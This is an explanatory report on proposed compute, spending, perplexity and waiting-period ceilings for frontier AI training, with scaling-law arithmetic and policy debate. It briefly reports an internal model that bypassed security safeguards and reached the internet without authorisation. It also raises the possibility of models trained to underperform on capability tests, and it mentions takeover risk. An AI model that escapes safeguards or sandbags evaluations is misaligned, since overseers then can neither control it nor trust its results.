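# Compute and spending ceilings on frontier AI training: effects on design, capabilities and safety work

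## What is a compute or spending ceiling, and what does it limit?

A compute ceiling limits how much computation a developer may use to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A spending ceiling limits how much money the developer may spend on it. Developers train a model by using large amounts of data to adjust billions of internal numbers, and both ceilings rely on the fact that more computation in training has generally produced more capable models. Computation is also easier to regulate than most features of an AI system. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, points out that a developer can estimate the amount before training and that others can verify it afterwards.

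Interest in such limits grew in 2026. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. The following week, AI Futures Project wrote *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that relies heavily on limits on compute. But "a cap on compute" can mean several quite different rules, and a company barely affected by one might have to reorganise under another.

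### The units

"Compute" refers both to the hardware and to the amount of calculation the hardware does. The basic unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Pistillo and colleagues liken the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. A slow cluster of chips can do as much calculation as a fast one if it runs for longer.

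Companies tend to measure compute in GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit) in use for one hour. Some chips are much faster than others, so analysts convert them to a common unit, usually the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's rated speed on 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion operations per second. By that measure, Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two thirds of one.

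To get from FLOP to dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Cost is then GPU-hours times the hourly price of a chip, which Denain and Wu assume is $1.50 to $3.00. Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice, and they assume 15 to 35% for the main phase of training.

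A training run of 10^24 FLOP uses about a quarter of the compute used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An H100 chip is rated at roughly 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 25% utilisation, the run needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours, or 47 days on 1,000 chips, and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Under the most and least favourable of Denain and Wu's assumptions, the same run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

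The amount of FLOP a developer gets from a GPU-hour depends on the training method and the numerical precision. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a task, uses chips less efficiently. At 10% utilisation, 10^24 FLOP would take 2.8 million GPU-hours. A cap in GPU-hours therefore restricts reinforcement learning more than a cap in FLOP does. An H100 also performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train in 8-bit precision gets more FLOP out of the same hours.

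Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The run above equals about forty minutes of that fleet's time.

### Where a developer's compute goes

Most of that time goes to work other than training named models. Developers run small-scale experiments, generate data, and train models that they never release. They also run finished models (inference) for paying customers and inside the company, where the models write code or take part in tests. Some compute goes to safety research and to classifiers that watch for misuse, and some chips sit idle.

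Dean and Larsen, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), propose that companies regularly publish this division and let an outside auditor check it. They include a sample disclosure with illustrative figures, which are not measurements of any company.

| Use of compute | Share in the example | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | Experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training of more capable models, internal inference in support of these |
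| Serving customers | 19% | Inference through apps and programming interfaces |
| Customer service that is trained on | 2% | Customer inference that feeds back into training |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | Monitors that check for misuse |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | Research with minimal effect on capabilities |
| Idle | 7% | Spare chips, downtime, new racks not yet in use |

The shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%. Dean and Larsen count the 2% towards capabilities, which brings that total to 66%. Internal inference has no separate row because they divide it according to the work it supports. For example, inference for a coding agent that helps with an experiment on training methods counts towards capabilities, but inference for a safety evaluation with little effect on capabilities does not. They concede that the line is hard to draw precisely, and they count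 work that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities research.

The 64% also combines final training runs with everything that precedes them, a distinction that matters a great deal for ceilings. Evidence on how spending divides between the two comes from only three companies. Denain and Wu compared what OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over roughly comparable twelve-month periods, so final runs were a minority of spending across a wide range of budgets. The error bars are wide, and the final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat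 higher than their share of spending, because experiments waste more chip time.

### Ceiling, threshold and minimum share

A ceiling forbids developers from exceeding a given level of compute or spending, whereas a threshold lets them exceed it but imposes duties such as reporting or testing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold that covered models above 10^26 operations without forbidding them. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a threshold should serve as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself.

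Writers on the subject do not consistently distinguish "ceiling" from "threshold". The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit all training above a "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, which makes that threshold a ceiling. Their "Monitored Threshold" of 10^22 FLOP, above which a developer would need approval and supervision, is closer to a threshold in the ordinary sense, although an authority that can refuse approval can turn it into a ceiling case by case. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use "compute threshold" differently, for the amount of compute at which breaking an agreement becomes possible and inspectors must start to watch.

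A minimum share, or floor, requires a developer to devote at least a given part of its compute to a named use, and so caps the compute left for everything else. AI Futures Project suggests, as one option, that US companies spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results they publish. This would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. Requiring companies to spend 100% on inference for customers would pause training.

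The types can also be used in sequence. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a system that would cap nothing until a company crosses a threshold for risky automated AI research. Crossing it would trigger incentives to move compute out of that research and into inference or safety work.

### Five things a ceiling can limit

Larsen and Dean (2026) observe in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that any rule that slows AI development must either reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. Proposals differ in which quantity they limit, and each leaves some other quantity unrestricted.

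A cap on **FLOP per training run** limits the size of one run but not experiments, inference or the number of runs. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A per-run cap at the level of GPT-4.5 would not have limited that growth. Such a cap also does not limit better algorithms, which let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. For this reason, the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts certain kinds of AI research as well as the size of runs.

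**Hardware.** A cap on the chips a developer holds leaves it free to choose what to run on them, and for how long. The same draft treaty would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. On the assumptions of the worked example, 16 H100s would need eight years for a run of 10^24 FLOP but only about a month for one of 10^22, so the chip limit backs up the FLOP limits fairly well. A ceiling on hardware *owned* would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, because cloud companies own virtually all the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. Enforcing the 16-chip limit would also require finding the chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites of about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and above.

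**A cap on the share of compute that goes to research** leaves the total free to grow. Larsen and Dean model a 15% limit on capabilities research. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget. If a developer's compute tripled every year, then within a year and a half 15% of its total would be more compute than 64% of its starting total, the share in the specimen disclosure. The research allowance also depends on what counts toward the total. Microsoft and other cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding that compute could change its figures for the two developers by 10 to 25%. A developer allowed to include it would have a larger total and therefore a larger research allowance.

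A spending cap doesn't fix how much compute a developer can buy. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute, or 42% of what OpenAI spent, yet an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's own. The memo is a rival's estimate, and Epoch AI offers several explanations for the mismatch, including Anthropic's use of cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. If the figures are even roughly right, a $7 billion cap would have cut OpenAI's cloud spending by more than half without affecting Anthropic's. Prices also change over time. Computing has become cheaper for decades, but CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, reported in May 2026 that the rental price of an H100 had risen. When a shortage raises prices, a fixed budget buys less compute.

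A cap on **the measured ability of the model** doesn't limit compute or money, and it rewards any method that keeps the measured score down. AI Futures Project describes a version that limits which models a company may use to automate its own AI research. For example, the company might be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, or only those below a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The company could still train and sell stronger models. Of the five limits, this one is closest to what most advocates of ceilings care about, but it depends on tests that developers have a motive to game. AI Futures Project thinks companies might train models to underperform on purpose, and that auditors could probably detect it.

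### Who or what sets the ceiling

A ceiling can come from a law. The US export rule that CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* analyses dictated who could import advanced chips and how many, which amounts to a hardware ceiling for the countries concerned. A ceiling can also come from an agreement between states or companies, like the draft treaty above. A grant sets one too, because a university group with a fixed sum for cloud computing can buy only so many GPU-hours. Scarcity can set a ceiling without anyone intending it. CNAS describes leading US companies that could not get enough chips in 2026 and had to ration them; Anthropic tightened its limits on customers' use at peak hours. Chinese developers work under a much lower limit. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, reports an estimate that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much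 compute as Chinese ones, even after counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

Nearly all the evidence on how AI developers behave under a ceiling comes from limits set by grants and scarcity, and it applies only partly to limits set by laws and agreements. A developer short of chips designs around the shortage much as it would design around a legal cap, so the engineering lessons should hold up reasonably well. But that developer is free to buy more chips as soon as it can, and its richer rivals face no limit, so it has a strong incentive to use its compute to catch up. A law that also bound its rivals would change that incentive, perhaps by a lot.

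The rest of this report covers what developers build when they cannot just use more compute, what happens to safety work when it has to compete for a fixed budget, and what engineers and managers did in fields that have had caps for decades, such as spacecraft, hospitals, racing cars and warships. It draws on those fields because there are still few capped frontier AI projects.

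## What ceilings on frontier training have been proposed, and is any in force?

The best-known laws on frontier AI set thresholds for regulation but no ceiling on training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, run adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, notes that none of the three laws limits how quickly models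 can improve themselves.

Anthropic backed laws that required only disclosure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that rules written before the risks were clear might have created pointless work and missed the most serious dangers, whereas disclosure would produce the evidence for more precise laws later.

A threshold could still act as a ceiling if developers shrank their models to avoid the duties it triggers. This would be an odd choice for the largest companies, which can afford much larger runs and would give up a great deal of capability to avoid some testing and reporting. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $220 million, while OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026. A small developer whose next model would fall just above the European threshold has more reason to shrink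 it.

Some companies restricted their own training in late 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its more capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

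A company can drop such limits at any time, and competition gives it reasons to. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* explains that each week of delay lets a competitor win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 so it could loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without them. Most of the proposals below would therefore bind several companies at once.

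### Limits on compute

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed two hard caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). One would limit the training of any model to 10^27 FLOP, which costs about $2.2 billion on the assumptions above. The other would limit the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the rated 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. The speed cap matters because developers can often get better answers from a trained model by giving it more compute while it runs. In Aguirre's illustration, the US government would first tell companies to stop larger runs, then require licences, and then seek agreement with other countries. He aims to keep developers from building autonomous systems that match or exceed people in general ability.

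The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. It would prohibit training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, while Aguirre's caps would allow far larger ones.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project offered four options for the US government to impose on US companies, mainly to reduce existential risk. It suggests starting with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only internally. The group thinks the government could use the 100% inference requirement to enforce a pause with almost no preparation. It regards a pause as a stopgap, because companies might generate training data in advance for use once the pause ended, and their human researchers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

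The minimum shares for outside customers (70%) and published safety research (25%) would come next. A company might try to evade the customer minimum by having a customer generate training data for it, so companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. The safety share might start at only 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies misused all of it. Officials would regularly measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

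In November, Dean and Larsen instead proposed directly capping the share of compute used for capabilities research. They model a 15% limit, three times the 5% that the August shares would leave for capabilities research. The cap would also give companies more freedom, because they would decide how to divide the other 85% among customers, safety research and idle chips.

### Limits on models used in research, and on risk

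Both of the remaining August options limit something other than compute. One is the nine-month lag on the models companies use for AI research. Auditors would have to judge whether what models were doing counted as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks feasible after some trial and error. The public would get each new model before the company could use it to build the next one, the reverse of the present order.

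This lag is also politically attractive because it would barely affect a company whose models contributed little to research, so people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development have little reason to oppose it. Compared with minimum shares, it would allow faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. Its advocates see this as an advantage because they expect the most dangerous period to come late.

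The AI Futures Project thinks the best option is a ceiling on risk itself, if governments can run it competently. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a maximum, such as 1% a month.

That figure comes from an illustration in which the AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed transition from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that regulation could lower the risk to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a constant risk of just under 1% per company-month adds up to 40%. By comparison,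 the US aviation regulator requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. The group calls its own figure enormously high and doubts that companies could easily meet even that.

A risk ceiling would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, which a compute cap doesn't do. But it would depend entirely on the assessors, who would have to estimate the risk of an unprecedented event while under pressure from the companies. A government could also use their judgements to punish a company it disliked.

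### Pachocki's perplexity limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different quantity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The usual form of the measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

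log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this log score, which would be zero for a perfect predictor. If the logarithms are natural, as is standard, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and 0.70 means about 50%.

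Pachocki regards pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence and other techniques as ways of harnessing it. To support this view, OpenAI published scores for models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. After an upgrade to a model scoring about 0.76, its systems began answering long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

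In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. These figures call for some caution because OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

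Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it. One such achievement could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that he wants an industry standard to set the first limit and hopes that others will follow. He considers this urgent because AI could produce fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than people learn to monitor the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki gave neither a number for the limit nor a starting date.

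Pachocki names four difficulties with the perplexity measure (quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*), and the AI Futures Project answered them ten days later. One difficulty is that developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief made the same complaint, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

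Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. And because some text is inherently unpredictable, perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, small improvements in perplexity would mean large gains in intelligence. Larsen and colleagues treat both problems as questions of when to apply a limit, and they think the case for slowing down is already strong enough. That answer will persuade only readers who share their view of the danger, and anyone choosing a second or third limit would still have to deal with the unknown floor.

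A more serious problem is that perplexity misses whatever developers do after pretraining, including training a model to reason step by step, which greatly increases its abilities without lowering its score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Larsen and colleagues largely concede the point. They think further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

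They add that a company could deliberately raise its model's perplexity. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a company had chosen an unusual way of dividing text into tokens in order to raise perplexity.

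The other difficulty is overhang, which is progress that a limit holds back and a company can use all at once when the limit ends. Researchers under a perplexity cap could keep finding better algorithms without applying them. Those algorithms might leak to others, or let a company that abandoned the cap catch up very quickly. A compute cap also creates an overhang, because it leaves chips that a company can switch back to research. Larsen and colleagues still conclude that a perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and that it would work better alongside limits on research into pretraining algorithms.

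### Amodei's waiting period and the Sanders-Casar ban

Amodei published an outline for US legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, lists its main elements. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Independent testers would examine the models, the government could block unsafe ones, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

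The waiting period is the same kind of limit as the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, but at most a third as long. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objects that it would still let the industry get dangerously close to the self-improvement that Amodei says he opposes. Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first and that companies can build it safely.

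Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay the same day. They want limits on how far AI systems' intelligence may exceed people's, with new safeguards at each level, because people may be unable to understand or challenge a far more intelligent system even if its goals are good. There is no agreed way to measure that gap.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. It is unlikely to become law, even after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats.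 According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, narrower measures have better prospects. One would require companies to secure their models against theft before training more powerful ones, which amounts to a ceiling that a company can lift by improving its security.

| Proposal | What it limits | Level | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Compute to train a model; speed at which it runs | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second | Proposal |
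| Scher and colleagues | Compute to train a model; chips outside monitored sites | 10^24 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | Draft treaty |
| AI Futures Project, pause | All work on frontier capabilities | 100% of compute to outside customers | Proposal |
| AI Futures Project, minimum shares | Compute left for capabilities research | At most 5% | Proposal |
| AI Futures Project, lag | Models used in AI research | At least nine months old | Proposal |
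| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | Estimated existential risk from each company | For example, 1% a month | Proposal |
| Dean and Larsen | Share of compute for capabilities research | 15% in their modelling | Proposal |
| Pachocki | Log-perplexity, with other measures | None set | Proposal, with Altman's backing |
| Altman and Brockman | Gap between AI and human intelligence | None set | Proposal |
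| Amodei | Use of new models to develop successors | Wait of 60 to 90 days | Outline for legislation |
| Anthropic's own rule | Use of its new frontier models in capabilities research | Wait of 14 days | Company experiment |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence; advanced development | Permanent ban; temporary pause | Bill in Congress |

### The case against ceilings

Opponents of ceilings worry about losing the benefits of better models, which might speed up medicine and science. Amodei gives AI's benefits as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. Supporters answer that a ceiling on new models leaves the existing ones in use. 80,000 Hours argues that businesses and researchers have barely begun to exploit those. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* makes a similar case, saying that current abilities could drive years of growth given enough data centres. This answer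 is more convincing for a short pause than for a permanent ban, because some discoveries, including medical ones, may need models that nobody has built yet.

The objection that carries most weight in Washington is that if the US slows down and China does not, China might build the most powerful systems first. ChinaTalk disputes the premise that Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind the US, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from US models, copy proven techniques or pick up leaked ideas. If US companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if US development stopped completely.

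The US lead in hardware also helps. Suppose US companies cut capabilities research from 64% of their compute, the figure in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, to 15%, while Chinese companies stayed at 64%. A sixteen-fold US advantage in research compute would shrink to slightly under four-fold. ChinaTalk expects that under limits on inputs the US would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. These are estimates, and they support a temporary limit much better than an indefinite one. The AI Futures Project itself thinks the US acting alone could gain at most about a year, and anything longer would need an agreement with China.

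A ceiling might also entrench the companies that are already ahead. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks. They warn against rules that disadvantage more cautious developers and against a regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who supports many of Amodei's proposals, gives some reason for this worry. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

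The AI Futures Project answers that a compute limit applies equally to every frontier company and leaves officials little discretion to abuse. A company might still bribe someone to ignore a violation, but investigators could prove that more easily than bias in a risk assessment. How well this answers the objection depends on the kind of limit. A cap on the size of a training run restrains only companies rich enough to reach it, so it helps smaller rivals. A cap on the share of compute used for research preserves the leaders' advantage, because 15% of a large fleet of chips is far more than 15% of a small one.

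Critics also object that compute is a poor proxy for danger. A fixed FLOP cap allows more capable models each year as algorithms improve. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. The AI Futures Project accepts a related criticism of its own minimum shares, that a constant percentage adds most of its extra time at low levels of capability, when that time is least valuable.

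Supporters of compute limits reply that auditors can count compute, whereas nobody knows how to measure danger directly. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued in November that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what a model might do later. They fear that companies would continue to take the same risks with official approval. Their argument counts equally against Amodei's plan and the risk ceiling that their own organisation called the ideal regime in August.

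## How does a developer design a model to fit a fixed compute budget?

A developer that can afford only one large training run must settle the model's design before the run starts. The biggest choice is how to divide the compute between a larger model and more training data. A simple approximation links the two for a standard language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens of training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. With C fixed, a developer who doubles the size of the model must halve the amount of text.

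### Model size against training data

Until 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to train larger models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

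Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results to a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss (the log-perplexity in Pachocki's proposal), and lower is better. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when making the model 1% larger would reduce it as much as adding 1% more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text.

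They tested the prediction with a model called Chinchilla, which took about the same compute to train as Gopher but had only 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model as training nears its end. The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for these adjustments in every run, and a model judged partway through a long schedule looks worse than one whose schedule ended at that point.

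Chinchilla's proportions gave developers a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the rule works out as follows:

10^24 = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(10^24 ÷ 120) ≈ 91 billion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 1.8 trillion tokens

The rule is approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways, and for Gopher's budget the answers ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. They had only two large runs to compare, and other researchers later criticised the wide error bars and the disagreement between the methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but that the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts were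 used. Because this check reanalysed the original runs, it makes the 2022 calculation more trustworthy but doesn't show whether 20 is right for different data or a different kind of model.

### Counting the compute spent on using the model

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer also has to run the model, which takes about 2N FLOP for every token the model reads or writes. For the model with 91 billion parameters, that is about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. After 5.5 trillion tokens, running the model for customers would have used as much compute as training it.

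A smaller model trained for longer can perform as well as a larger one and take less compute to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Doubov and Frankle, 2024) uses exponents of 0.336 for model size and 0.283 for data, which allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. If the developer halved the model to 46 billion parameters, reaching the same loss would take about 4.4 trillion tokens of text, or 97 per parameter, and 21% more training compute. The smaller model would then need half as much compute for each token it processed in use, which would offset the extra training compute after about 2.3 trillion tokens.

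A ceiling on training compute rules out that exchange. At 10^24 FLOP, the smaller model could train on only 3.7 trillion tokens, and its loss would be about 2% further above the floor. Many developers would accept that small penalty for a model that costs half as much to run. A ceiling on training and use together would allow the full exchange, and would favour it whenever the developer expected enough customers.

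The savings depend on how heavily people use the model. In one of Sardana and colleagues' examples, a model with 7 billion parameters processes 200 billion tokens for its users, which takes about a fifth of its total compute. Replacing it with an equally good 5.4-billion-parameter model saves only 2.6% of that total. In another example, use takes nearly two fifths of the compute, and the best replacement saves 9.1%.

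Developers of small models now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 8 trillion, almost 900 per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites both models and argues that even longer training is worthwhile if a model gets several attempts at each question.

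They compared models that had the same training budget, 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, and the same compute budget for answering. A model that needs less compute per attempt can make more attempts. A model with 37 million parameters could make 27 attempts with the compute that a model with 455 million needed for about two. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, the small model got at least one attempt right on 49.9% of questions, compared with 27.3% for the best model with roughly Chinchilla's proportions. By the formula above, the small model had trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter. The long-trained models did better on all eight tests, although on some of them both kinds failed almost every question.

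These results may not carry over to frontier models, because every model in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters. The scoring also assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt. Programmers can often do that by running tests on the code, but a person asking for medical advice usually can't. And long-trained models are harder to adapt afterwards. When Roberts and colleagues trained their models further on particular tasks, the best design moved some way back towards Chinchilla's proportions, though it was still much smaller than those proportions would suggest.

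A larger model can also use less compute per answer. Ted Moskovitz, who leads research on scaling at Anthropic, argues in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that a large model sometimes reaches an equally good answer in far fewer tokens. Generating an answer takes roughly 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of parameters, so a model five times larger uses less compute if it needs less than a fifth as many tokens. The size that uses the least compute will vary with the task, so a developer under a ceiling on total compute has reason to build more than one size.

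A developer can also train a model to reason at length before it answers, which moves compute from training to use. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model with extra training in reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have barely changed the score. But OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer on each question.

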